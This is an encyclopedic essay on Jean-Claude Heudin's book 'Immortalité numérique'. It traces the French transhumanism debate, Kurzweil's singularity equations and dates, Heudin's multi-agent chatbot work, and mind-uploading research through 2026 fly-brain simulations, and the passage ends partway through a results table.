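# Jean-Claude Heudin's "Immortalité numérique" on transhumanism, the singularity and mind uploading

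## Heudin, his book and the French debate on transhumanism up to 2014

*Immortalité numérique: intelligence artificielle et transcendance* ("Digital immortality: artificial intelligence and transcendence") is a 2014 popular book by Jean-Claude Heudin, a French researcher in artificial intelligence and artificial life. It is about the hope that computers will let people outlive their bodies. This hope is part of transhumanism, the movement holding that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Many transhumanists also expect a technological singularity, a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expects it in 2045.

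Mind uploading is the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two routes: gradually replacing the brain's parts with technology, or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. The phrase "immortalité numérique" also has broader uses. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Immortalité numérique* applies it to the work of Gordon Bell and Jim Gemmell, two Microsoft researchers who set out to record a whole life, from school reports and invoices to phone calls and bodily reactions. Bibard (2022), in *Et si… la technologie nous rendait immortels ?*, uses it for the first apps that let people "converse" with a dead relative. Both are forms of digital afterlife, meaning whatever remains of a dead person, or imitates one, in digital form. The phrase is loose enough that *Social construction of sociotechnological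 myths* uses it as a case study in how scientific research helps build myths about technology.

### An engineer of artificial creatures

Heudin came to these subjects from electronics. *La représentation de l'« intelligence artificielle » dans les œuvres audiovisuelles de science-fiction* (Bec, 2020) includes an interview with him and a career summary drawn from a press kit. Heudin worked for about ten years at large electronics and telecommunications companies. In 1988 he earned a doctorate at Orsay, south of Paris, with a thesis on a real-time system that combined several expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules) and on a microprocessor built for artificial intelligence. He then co-founded a company in the field and worked until 1995 on applications for defence and industry.

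The bibliography *Jean-Claude Heudin* lists at least 21 papers between 1985 and 2018. The early ones concern process control, a knowledge-based operating system for onboard use and a fast processor. From the later 1990s he published at conferences on artificial evolution, virtual worlds and intelligent agents. These subjects belong to artificial life, a field that studies living processes by building systems, mostly in software, that behave as living things do. Heudin started the international Virtual Worlds conferences of 1998 and 2000.

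By 2008 he was a professor and headed the research laboratory at the Institut de l'Internet et du Multimédia, a school in the Léonard de Vinci university complex at La Défense, outside Paris. Much of his work there concerned conversational agents, programs that talk with a user in ordinary language. Heudin (2011), in *The Media Equation and Artificial Creatures*, took up Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's theory that people respond to media much as they respond to other people, being polite to a machine and crediting it with a personality. He called the theory a good guide for designing interactive characters. In the same month he presented Complex Artificial Intelligence, his term for an approach in which intelligence emerges from the interactions of many small software agents.

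The best-known product of this line of work is a digital Mona Lisa from the Living Joconde project, which Heudin led with the artist Florent Aziosmanoff. Diccan's *Art at Laval Virtual* describes the project as resting on a "bio-inspired engine". TimesLIVE's *Mona's in a mood again* (2015) reported that some 40 technicians and artists worked on the portrait, which frowns, purses its lips and follows viewers with its eyes. Heudin explained that the portrait reacts "according to her mood". The design does not require it to feel anything, and much of Heudin's career has dealt with the difference between seeming alive and being alive.

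His popular books trace the same theme through history. Odile Jacob published *Les Créatures artificielles* in January 2008 and gives its English title as *Artificial Life* (Heudin, 2008). The book runs from Palaeolithic painting to the decline of traditional artificial intelligence in the early 1980s, then covers computer networks, cyberpunk and video games, and ends with the technical and ethical problems ahead. In its description of the book, the publisher mentions "cyber-ghosts that haunt computer memories" and artificially enhanced humans, and asks whether the old warnings against playing God are out of date. The description of the illustrated album *Robots and Avatars* (Heudin, 2009) also mentions these ghosts. *Immortalité numérique* therefore takes up a motif that had been present in Heudin's books since 2008.

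### The book and the film

The firmest evidence about the book's contents comes from an article on cinema, Marc Arino's *Viralités, parasitages et piratages dans Transcendance (2014) de Wally Pfister*. Arino dates the book to 2014 but uses a 2016 edition published by Science-eBook. He cites pages up to 273, so that edition is at least that long. Arino deposited the article in an open archive in January 2017, and the journal *TrOPICS* published it in 2019.

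Arino quotes Heudin eight times, on strong artificial intelligence, the singularity, transcendence, mind uploading, the convergence of the sciences, transhumanism and the Japanese animated film *Ghost in the Shell*. The quotations are a reliable record of Heudin's wording on these topics, but they are a small sample, chosen to explain a film. They do not show how Heudin ordered his argument, what he concluded or whether he discussed chatbots that imitate the dead. Arino adds that Heudin's analysis corroborates five statements from the French press. One is an April 2016 forecast by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thought the technology for a machine takeover was several decades away, if not centuries. The quoted passages support Arino on definitions, but none of them contains a forecast of that kind.

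The film is Wally Pfister's *Transcendence*, released in France as *Transcendance*, a word Heudin also uses in his subtitle. The blog post *Transcendance* (2014), written the day after the premiere, dates the general release to 18 April. The entry *Transcendence* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction names Jack Paglen as the writer and Johnny Depp as the lead, playing the artificial intelligence researcher Will Caster. Early in the story, Caster lectures on a connected, conscious machine whose analytical power would exceed the combined intelligence of everyone who has ever lived. He says he calls this transcendence, though some researchers call it the singularity. A man in the audience asks whether he wants to create a god, and later shoots him with a polonium bullet. With a month to live, Caster lets his wife Evelyn and his colleague Max Waters scan his brain and load it into their supercomputer.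 The new Will spreads through the internet, heals the sick and connects them to himself, and finally accepts a computer virus that destroys him. Arino records that the film failed with critics and at the box office.

Heudin knew the film and explained its title. On page 157 he writes that transhumanists use the word "transcendance" to refer to the singularity while going beyond it. For him, the word means both the moment when an artificial intelligence becomes able to progress and grow more complex without human intervention, and an attitude of total confidence in technological progress, to which humanity would abandon its destiny. The subtitle names a transhumanist idea that the film had just made topical. An allusion to the film is likely, given the shared year and this passage. However, the passage comes from the 2016 edition, which may differ from the first, and Heudin does not say there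 why he chose his subtitle. The idea is also much older than the film. The biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in a 1951 lecture and a 1957 book, wanted a name for the belief that the human species can transcend itself.

Starting from a film comes naturally to Heudin, who told Bec that he had often explained research through science fiction, in lectures such as "Mythe et réalité". He sees the genre as a thought experiment about what inventions may do to people. Most films caricature artificial intelligence too much to inform anyone seriously about it, and he wanted the public to have proper studies as well.

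Heudin's judgement on uploading, on page 159, is the most explicit of the eight passages. He imagines that someone could scan the entire neural structure of a brain and reproduce it in a computer powerful enough to simulate it in reasonable time. This would certainly advance knowledge of the brain, he writes, but it seems to him "extremely improbable" that the model's behaviour could pass for that of the biological brain. He then asks the reader to imagine waking up blind, deaf and mute, with no sensation anywhere in the body. He says that loading a mind into a computer means being a brain in a jar, cut off from reality.

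The first of these two objections denies that the copy would behave like the original. Heudin gives no reason in the quoted lines, but he had argued in 2011 that a "complexity barrier" separates any complex system from its model, and he probably had this in mind. The second objection grants the copy an inner life, since only a being with experiences can suffer from losing its senses. It applies to an upload without eyes, ears or a body, and much less to one with cameras and microphones or a simulated body. The film shows both cases. An uploaded monkey neither eats nor sleeps and only screams, until the machine begs its makers to switch it off. Will Caster, by contrast, has screens, networks and eventually a new body, and the dispute in his case is about identity. Max believes that the program may be conscious without being Will, while Evelyn trusts the private memories that appear on the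 screen.

### Four ambitions under one name

Transhumanists do not all want the same thing, and a judgement on one of their aims may not apply to another. Max More, one of the movement's founders, wrote a list of amendments to the human constitution, which *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques* summarises. He wanted to remove the body's defects, extend the senses, memory and intelligence, control emotions judged irrational, and end the "tyranny" of ageing and death. His programme thus includes both repairing a damaged retina and abolishing death.

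Repair is the least disputed. Heudin includes regenerative medicine in his account of the "NBIC convergence" of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He describes it as a natural cooperation in which each field contributes to the others. Work on materials at the molecular scale yields better electronic components. Faster computer networks can then handle the data needed for research on the genome and the brain, and knowledge of living systems may in turn lead to new computer designs or algorithms. The passage reads as a plain endorsement of the science.

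Enhancement means raising a capacity above the ordinary human level, but it is hard to distinguish from repair. The interview *L'homme augmenté existe déjà !* (2017) opens by suggesting that people who can cure the worst diseases and talk to anyone on Earth are already enhanced. That usage is too broad to be useful, since nobody could oppose enhancement in that sense. Heudin instead separates research from transhumanism by purpose. On page 231 he regrets that the idea of NBIC convergence has become a synonym for transhumanism, which he defines as a philosophy that sets out to transform humanity radically. He adds that scientists can obviously work across disciplines without wanting to alter human beings fundamentally or create a "post-human". His distinction leaves open whether the transhumanist programme would succeed and whether it would be wrong to try.

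At its limit, life extension would produce what French writers call the "amortal" human, who would no longer die of age or illness but could still die in an accident. Blocquaux and Hétier (2017), in *La caution scientifique au cœur des discours transhumanistes*, distinguish the amortal from the immortal, and this distinction explains why uploading matters so much to the movement. However good medicine became, an accident could still destroy the body, so abolishing death altogether would require something like a backup copy of the person. In his quoted remarks, Heudin discusses the backup, about which he is sceptical, but not medical life extension.

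In a 2016 article that Arino quotes, the philosopher Luc Ferry divides the movement at about the same place. His "biological transhumanists" claim descent from traditional humanism, particularly from Condorcet and the Enlightenment belief that human beings can improve without limit. His "cybernetic posthumanists", whose main representative is Kurzweil, are radical materialists who want to merge people with computers. Almost all of Heudin's objections apply to the second group.

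### The French dispute

The book appeared just as the subject was reaching a wide French public. According to La Vie des idées (2018), transhumanism had been little known only a few years earlier, but by January 2018 it filled television programmes and special issues of magazines. One of those issues, from October 2014, included Philosophie magazine's *Silicon Valley* (2014), part of a dossier on liberty, inequality and immortality for which a reporter toured Californian laboratories and companies. Everyone he met had some tie to the Singularity University, which Kurzweil founded and the investor Peter Thiel helped to fund.

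A month later, from 20 to 22 November, Paris hosted what *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes* calls the first transhumanist conference in France. The text is a satire by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group hostile to transhumanism. In it, a malfunctioning cyborg from the future, nostalgic for its human origins, has a colleague upload it into the past, where it lands among the speakers. The text may not be a reliable record of what they said, but it is better evidence of how early an organised opposition had formed.

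The movement also had an organisation in France, the Association française transhumaniste, or AFT-Technoprog. Its president is Marc Roux, a historian by training, according to the publisher's note on Roux and Njoh Mouelle (2018). The association calls its position technoprogressive, a term generally used for the view that enhancement should come with social justice and public safeguards. This position differs somewhat from the libertarian strain that French journalists associated with California.

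The philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier had been criticising the movement since his 2009 book *Demain les posthumains*. He is concerned more with why its promises attract people than with whether they are feasible. According to Besnier (2023), people no longer feel able to master the objects they produce, and they have come to think less of themselves beside a technical world that overwhelms them. Transhumanism offers them a way out of this weariness through the end of the human. Besnier therefore rejects the lineage that Ferry's first group claims, because progress in the older sense would preserve humanity's chances, whereas transhumanism breaks with humanity.

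Heudin told Bec that Western anxiety about intelligent machines has religious roots, because the Bible forbids making likenesses of living things and for centuries people expected to be punished for it. He also cited the ordinary worry of losing one's place to a machine. His account of the fear is compatible with Besnier's account of the hope, since a culture can both dread and envy its artificial creatures. But Besnier's argument would hold even if uploading worked perfectly, while Heudin's case against uploading depends on what a simulation can do.

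The sharpest attack on the science came after Heudin's book, in March 2018, when the neuroscientists Danièle Tritsch and Jean Mariani published *Ça va pas la tête !*, whose subtitle calls transhumanism an imposture. Their opinion piece in CNRS Le Journal, *Transhumanisme*, asks readers to separate publicity and "demiurgic" promises from scientific results, and points out that Google, Facebook and other companies with private interests were trying to define good ethical practice. Tritsch and Mariani do not reject brain implants, gene therapy or bionic prostheses out of hand, but they want vigilance about their uses. The English version in CNRS News notes that these views are not necessarily those of the CNRS, the French national research organisation.

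The physician and essayist Laurent Alexandre is the most visible French forecaster of radical life extension. In a June 2018 debate with the biologist Jacques Testart, reported in Gènéthique's *Jacques Testart vs Laurent Alexandre*, he conceded that science creates as many problems as it solves but did not believe that anyone could stop it. Alexandre (2024), in *ChatGPT va nous rendre immortels*, went further and forecast a world of immortal post-humans whose minds, emotions and memories would survive the body in dematerialised form. Neither statement is a direct reply to Tritsch and Mariani. Saying that a development cannot be stopped assumes that it is under way, which the two neuroscientists dispute in the case of a mind surviving outside its brain.

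## Kurzweil's singularity and Heudin's account of machine intelligence, 2005 to 2026

The best-known argument that machines will become more intelligent than humans is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress grows exponentially or faster because each advance speeds up later ones. The idea of a singularity is older. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s saw progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. He also cites I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design the next generation of machines, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who adopted the word "singularity" in the 1980s. Kurzweil added a law of growth and predicted dates, which he set out at length in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

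### The growth law and its dates

The derivation is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book (2005). Let V be computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and let W be the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = c₁W. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, as W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), with better knowledge yielding better computers, which speed up further gains in knowledge.

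Kurzweil then accounts for people spending more on computing as it becomes more useful. He lets this spending, N, grow exponentially too, as N = c₃ exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t) W. The growth rate rises exponentially, which makes W an exponential of an exponential. As evidence, he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

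Neither curve contains a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. That requires stronger feedback, such as dW/dt = W². If W starts at 1, the solution is W = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* places the threshold between V = W, which gives only exponential growth, and V = W². Kurzweil accepts that his singularity is not a mathematical one. He writes that growth rates stay finite, and he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He uses the term for a period in which change looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

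Kurzweil gives two dates for this process, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes both. He predicts that by 2029 an artificial intelligence will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they created. Transhumanists who hope to escape death need the second prediction, which goes beyond what machines can do and requires people to merge with them.

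Kurzweil bases his dates on estimates of hardware capacity. He puts the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, enough in his view to reproduce what each region does, and estimates that simulating every connection would take about 10¹⁹. Ten billion brains at the lower figure make 10²⁶, his estimate for the whole human race. In the appendix, a thousand dollars buys one brain's worth of calculation around 2023 and humanity's worth around 2049. He chose 2045 for the singularity because he expected a thousand dollars to buy humanity's worth by the mid-2040s, when a trillion dollars of yearly spending would buy a billion times as much. By his own formula, however, a thousand dollars would buy only about a fortieth of humanity's capacity in 2045 and would not buy all of it until four years later.

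The step from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ is a ten-billionfold increase, or about 33 doublings. Starting in 2023, it would take 25 years at nine months per doubling, ending in 2048. At one year per doubling, the pace Kurzweil reported in 2001, it would take 33 years and end in 2056. At two years per doubling, it would take 66 years and end in 2089. His date therefore requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and in the formula it falls from about eleven months in 2023 to eight in 2049. If growth is exponential but the second exponential doesn't hold, the date could come four decades later. That delay matters to anyone hoping to live until then. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045 and 141 in 2089.

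### Heudin's crowd of small programs

Heudin's documented remarks on the singularity are mostly about what the word means. In his passage on "transcendance", he sounds disapproving when he writes about humanity abandoning its destiny, but he gives no date and does not dispute Kurzweil's curve.

Heudin's public position in 2019 was more cautious about machines than Kurzweil's. In a talk reported in Societe Generale's *In search of Proustian AI*, he treated machine creativity as settled, since creativity has methods that a computer can run. Asked whether a machine feels, he said "I don't think so", though he called the question philosophical. He said a machine can express emotions and recognise them in others but cannot feel pain, and that "the human role remains central". He then answered the Proust questionnaire as a machine, giving its dream as "transcendence, hence access to consciousness"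 and its worst fear as becoming conscious. These answers are jokes, but they tie transcendence to consciousness, whereas the book used the word to mean progress without human help, which a machine could achieve without feeling anything.

His research offers a fuller view of machine intelligence. In April 2011 Heudin sorted earlier work into four families:

- Symbolic AI reduces intelligence to the manipulation of symbols, and its main product was the expert system.
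- Neuron-based AI builds networks of simplified nerve cells that learn. Heudin saw pattern recognition as its main field of application.
- Reactive AI, from the 1990s, tries to do without internal representations and starts from basic perception and movement.
- Distributed AI divides a task among software agents that together achieve what none could achieve alone.

Complex Artificial Intelligence borrows from all four. Its agents interact with their environment and with one another, and Heudin expected intelligence to appear "at the edge of order and chaos". The phrase comes from research on cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by simple local rules. Some grids freeze or repeat, others turn into noise, and a few keep producing varied structures. Heudin wanted a conversational system with enough order to respond to what the user says and enough chaos to avoid repeating itself.

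Heudin's test case was Ms House, a virtual psychoanalyst who offers to measure the user's IQ. He based her on the sarcastic doctor of the television series *House* and on Minna Bernays, Sigmund Freud's sister-in-law. *A Schizophrenic Approach for Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2011) describes a version made of 12 "nano-agents", small programs that run independently. One plays Minna, another speaks lines adapted from the series, and a third is a copy of Eliza, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing what people typed. Others ask IQ questions, profile the user's personality or respond to silence. By April 2011 the character had nearly 30 personalities, and Heudin was aiming for more than 100. He used "schizophrenic" as a metaphor and noted that the clinical term for multiple personalities is dissociative identity disorder.

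Each agent receives the user's sentence, works out a reply and sends it to the others with a numerical weight. A separate agent then picks one reply by roulette-wheel selection. If three replies have weights of 100, 50 and 50, the first has a 50% chance of being picked and the others 25% each. No agent directs the rest, and the randomness keeps the character from becoming predictable.

Heudin tried the same scripted conversation on Ms House, a version of Eliza and a chatbot called Alice. When the user asked whether the program was something stupid like Word, Ms House replied, "Is it still illegal to perform an autopsy on a living person?" This was the liveliest of the three answers, but it came from the agent loaded with adapted television dialogue, so much of the wit was a screenwriter's. The interactions produced a choice among lines that people had written beforehand. Heudin acknowledged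 that the result was sometimes incoherent, which he attributed to the fixed weights, and he left learning to later work. The experiment is fair evidence that several voices make a more entertaining character than one, but it provides only weak evidence about intelligence.

If Heudin was right about where intelligence comes from, faster hardware alone would not produce it. This is an inference from his 2011 work, not a claim he makes there. A badly organised swarm running a thousand times faster would give the same poor answers sooner. More computing power could still help by allowing more agents and more interactions, which he wanted. His stated aim also differed from Kurzweil's. He hoped for a "complementary machine intelligence" that would be better than people at handling masses of digital information, while people stayed better in most real-life situations.

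### Objections to the law

The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005) in *Singularity draft review*, pointed out that on then-current trends transistors would be smaller than atoms within about 15 years. Industry plans covered two or three more generations, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. Kurzweil had already said in 2001 that he expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. He argued that integrated circuits were the fifth computing technology in a row, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and that a sixth would take over. In the comments on Quiggin's review, Tyler Emerson defended the forecast by naming carbon nanotubes as the likely successor and citing a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ calculations per second for one kilogram of matter. Another commenter answered that plenty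 of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Physics does allow much faster computing, but that doesn't mean engineers will achieve it on schedule. In 2026 AI still runs on silicon integrated circuits rather than nanotubes, with very large numbers of them working in parallel.

Quiggin's economic objection is the better one. He noticed that technical progress outside computing and communications had slowed greatly, and that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He argued that the effect of cheap computing on the whole economy depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If people respond to falling prices by spending more on computing in total, computing takes a growing share of the economy and overall growth moves closer to computing's own rate. If they spend less in total, computing becomes almost free but contributes little to growth. Advocates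 of the singularity answered that nanotechnology and uploading would make slow cars unimportant, which assumes what they were trying to prove. Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near but would not rule out explosive economic growth driven by computing.

Another difficulty is that calculation is not intelligence. Ezratty (2016), a French writer on technology, noted that much digital progress comes from algorithms and software, whose improvement has no measure equivalent to Moore's Law for chips. Kurzweil can reply that his law covers knowledge of every kind, including faster algorithms, and that he expected the software of intelligence to come from studying the brain. But his dates rest on hardware prices, and the appendix contains no comparable curve for intelligent software. Ezratty was right about measurement, though his judgement that neural networks were advancing slowly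 in principle now looks wrong.

Other French-speaking critics have criticized the form of the argument. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris, called the singularity a myth in the title of his book, *Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017). The book's description uses the phrase "new millenarianism", which likens the singularity to religious expectations that the present world is about to end. The comparison may explain the idea's appeal, including that of its promise of immortality. But a prediction can satisfy a religious longing and still come true, so the comparison doesn't show whether machines will surpass people.

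Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, test the thesis against the basic principles of scientific work and conclude that it only looks scientific. They compare its advocates with pseudoscientists who use technical language to make a forecast look true. The criticism is partly fair, because a law under which every exhausted technology gives way to another is very hard to refute. Any slowdown can count as the pause before the next technology. Some of Kurzweil's units are also vague. He predicted 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the 2001 rate, but nobody can say what a year of progress is. But he also named dates and prices, and those predictions can be proved wrong.

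In about 2022, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks, objected in *Superintelligence* to press articles that repeated the 20,000-year figure and said AI might surpass the human brain by 2029. He wrote that the best researchers could not seriously make such predictions and had no consensus about the future pace of progress. His objection to false precision applies equally to confident predictions that human-level AI is a century away.

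### The record to December 2026

AI systems have improved quickly since Bengio wrote. In 2024, when the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, the leading models solved under 2% of its problems. Scores have risen greatly since. This progress does not show when AI will reach human level, but it makes predictions of an early date harder to dismiss.

Kurzweil's 2029 date now looks plausible. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 at about half. By that he means a machine that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do, which is a lower bar than Kurzweil's standard of everything any human being can do. Even if Kurzweil's date proves right, that would not confirm the reasoning behind it. He expected a thousand dollars to buy as much computing power as a human brain has,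 whereas the leading models depend on data centres that cost billions.

The feedback in Kurzweil's equations has better support than the price curve. In 2005, turning computing power into new knowledge still depended on human researchers. Language models now write code for AI research, so machines do part of that work. Kurzweil's law requires their part to keep growing, and a few years of AI-written code are not enough evidence to support a forecast to 2045.

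The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower transformation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it. They also warn that benchmarks are a poor measure of how useful a system is in real work. This warning applies to FrontierMath because a program can check the answers to its problems, unlike the results of much real work. Kurzweil's model leaves out the delay in adoption. In his equations, knowledge turns into better computers immediately, and no term represents the years that hospitals, courts or schools take to change.

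The 2045 claim remains open because none of this evidence concerns people merging with machines. Machines could rapidly become more capable on their own without people ever joining them. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (Sarosiek, 2025) makes the related criticism that Kurzweil's later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, is too idealistic about the ethical and social problems of such a change. A billionfold increase also depends on most of the 33 doublings, which are still to come.

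Heudin's technical bet did worse than Kurzweil's 2029 date. The advance came from large neural networks trained on enormous quantities of data, a family of methods he had associated mainly with pattern recognition, and swarms of small hand-built agents contributed little to it. Developers now run teams of cooperating agents, but each agent is typically a large trained network that can do far more alone than any of Ms House's personalities. His broader intuition was more accurate. Nobody writes a large network's replies in advance, and its abilities arise from the interactions of many simple units, although training shapes those units in a way that his roulette wheel could not. In 2011 he imagined his agents as assistants on smartphones, companions for elderly people living alone and teachers of foreign languages. All three exist in 2026 and run on trained networks.

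## Mind uploading and digital afterlives, from Heudin's 2011 argument to 2026

More capable machines would not by themselves let anyone outlive their body. "Digital immortality" covers two ways of trying to do so. One is to copy a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The other is to imitate a person's behaviour from the messages, recordings and photographs they leave behind. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls the first an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at a chosen level of biological detail, and the second a simulation, which only has to produce the same behaviour.

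Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. If a user asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a plausible memory, whereas an emulation would retrieve the real one or report that it is missing. Further training on the same diary would not turn the simulation into an emulation, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

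Heudin's documented verdict on uploading is a sceptical passage about copying, which Arino quotes. He spent years building conversational programs, but none of his documented remarks assesses chatbots that imitate the dead.

### Scanning, rebuilding and running a brain

The most studied route to a copy is whole brain emulation. Researchers first record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how strongly or quickly each neuron responds. After death they fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for the neurons, adjust the unknown values until the model reproduces the recorded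 activity, and test it on recordings they did not use for the adjustment. They can also connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with the animal's.

Complete brain maps exist only for small animals. The adult fruit fly's connectome, published in 2024, covers about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons, and called it the largest brain map to date. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a way to run all of those neurons on a single programmable chip.

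Researchers have mapped only small samples of mammal brains. The largest dense map of a mouse brain, from 2025, covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons, fewer than the fly's brain, but 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues count some 16,000 cells in it, of which people had fully checked 104.

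Imaging a whole human brain would produce an enormous amount of data. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes ten nanometres on each side, so at one byte per cube, its image takes up one petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Real scans differ in resolution and format. If each cubic millimetre takes 1.4 petabytes, a human brain of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, which implies 1.7 to 2.3 petabytes per cubic millimetre. They also report compression methods that shrink such data up to 128 times, which could reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13 exabytes, or 13,000 petabytes.

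The cost of mapping each neuron has also fallen, from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish. Better machines could reduce these large obstacles, and researchers can take as long as they need because the tissue is dead.

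Recording activity in a living brain is harder. By 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best results were about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, usually at speeds too slow to catch individual nerve impulses. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recording of mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose studying how brain structure determines activity in small animals, then using the results to infer a mammal's brain activity from its structure. A human emulation would depend on that inference being reliable.

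### The complexity barrier

Heudin's general argument against such copies dates from 8 April 2011, when he announced a lecture on colliding galaxies, human intelligence and digital avatars. He wrote that for complex systems there is "no possible equivalence" between the real phenomenon and its model. He attributed this to a "complexity barrier", a huge difference between the two in both the quantity and the kind of complexity.

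Heudin's second claim draws on the "uncanny valley", the roboticist Masahiro Mori's idea that a humanoid robot becomes disturbing when it looks almost human. Heudin extended this idea to every model of a complex system. He argued that details become exponentially more important as a model approaches the real thing, so a very small flaw can turn a sympathetic avatar into a monster or make a scientific model much less useful. He offered no scale for likeness or for the importance of a detail, so nobody can test whether the growth is exponential, only the weaker claim that small errors matter more as a model gets closer to the real thing.

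The post covers models of intelligence but does not mention uploading, so applying the barrier to uploads is an inference, though a natural one.

Whether the barrier rules out uploading depends on what "equivalence" means. If it means sameness in every physical detail, Heudin is right, but this is only a weak objection to emulation. Astronomers simulate colliding galaxies, his own first example, without representing every star, and the models still reproduce the long streams of stars that such collisions throw out. An emulation likewise has to match the brain only at a chosen level of detail. It could omit the exact positions of molecules if they make no difference to how the person thinks and acts.

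Heudin could reply that small differences grow in a complex system. If an error doubled every tenth of a second, a scan a thousand times more precise would delay the same error by only about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), or one second. No practical scan could predict a brain's exact activity for long under those conditions. But a tiny disturbance, such as a slightly warmer room, would also change the course of a living brain's activity, and nobody would conclude that the person had become someone else. A useful copy needs the same memories, abilities and dispositions, which may be much more stable than the exact sequence of nerve impulses.

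The argument therefore depends on which details matter, a question Zanichelli and colleagues call unresolved. Besides neurons and synapses, these details may include glial cells, which support neurons, and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. If a person's character depended on the shapes of individual molecules throughout the brain, Heudin's barrier would be very hard to overcome in practice.

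### Evidence from simulated flies

Flies offer the best test so far. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains the simplest way to turn a connectome into a running model. Let Aᵢⱼ be the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if neuron j inhibits its targets. The strength of the connection is wᵢⱼ = kAᵢⱼ, where k is the same for the whole brain. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of this kind in 2024. It omits the real strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical differences between neurons.

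In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu heads engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory input to Shiu's brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons. Those readings direct separate controllers already trained to move like a fly. Eon Systems acknowledged that the simulated vision was somewhat "decorative", because it barely affected behaviour, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger were largely absent.

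Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a "digital sphinx", described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Her team attached a model of the worm's nervous system, with about 300 neurons, to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. It learned to do so, which means that a realistic walk is poor evidence that a fly's wiring produced it. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and said that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy". After the September map, hobbyists made demonstrations in which fly brains appeared to play video games. Mineault found the same weakness in these demonstrations, many of which relied mostly on training.

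In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a better experiment, which used no training and compared the real wiring with scrambled wiring. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's connectome, kept the settings of Shiu's model and put the network in a simulated body. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 odour sources behind walls.

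| Version of the fly | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Each neuron keeps its number and type of connections, but with shuffled partners | 18% |
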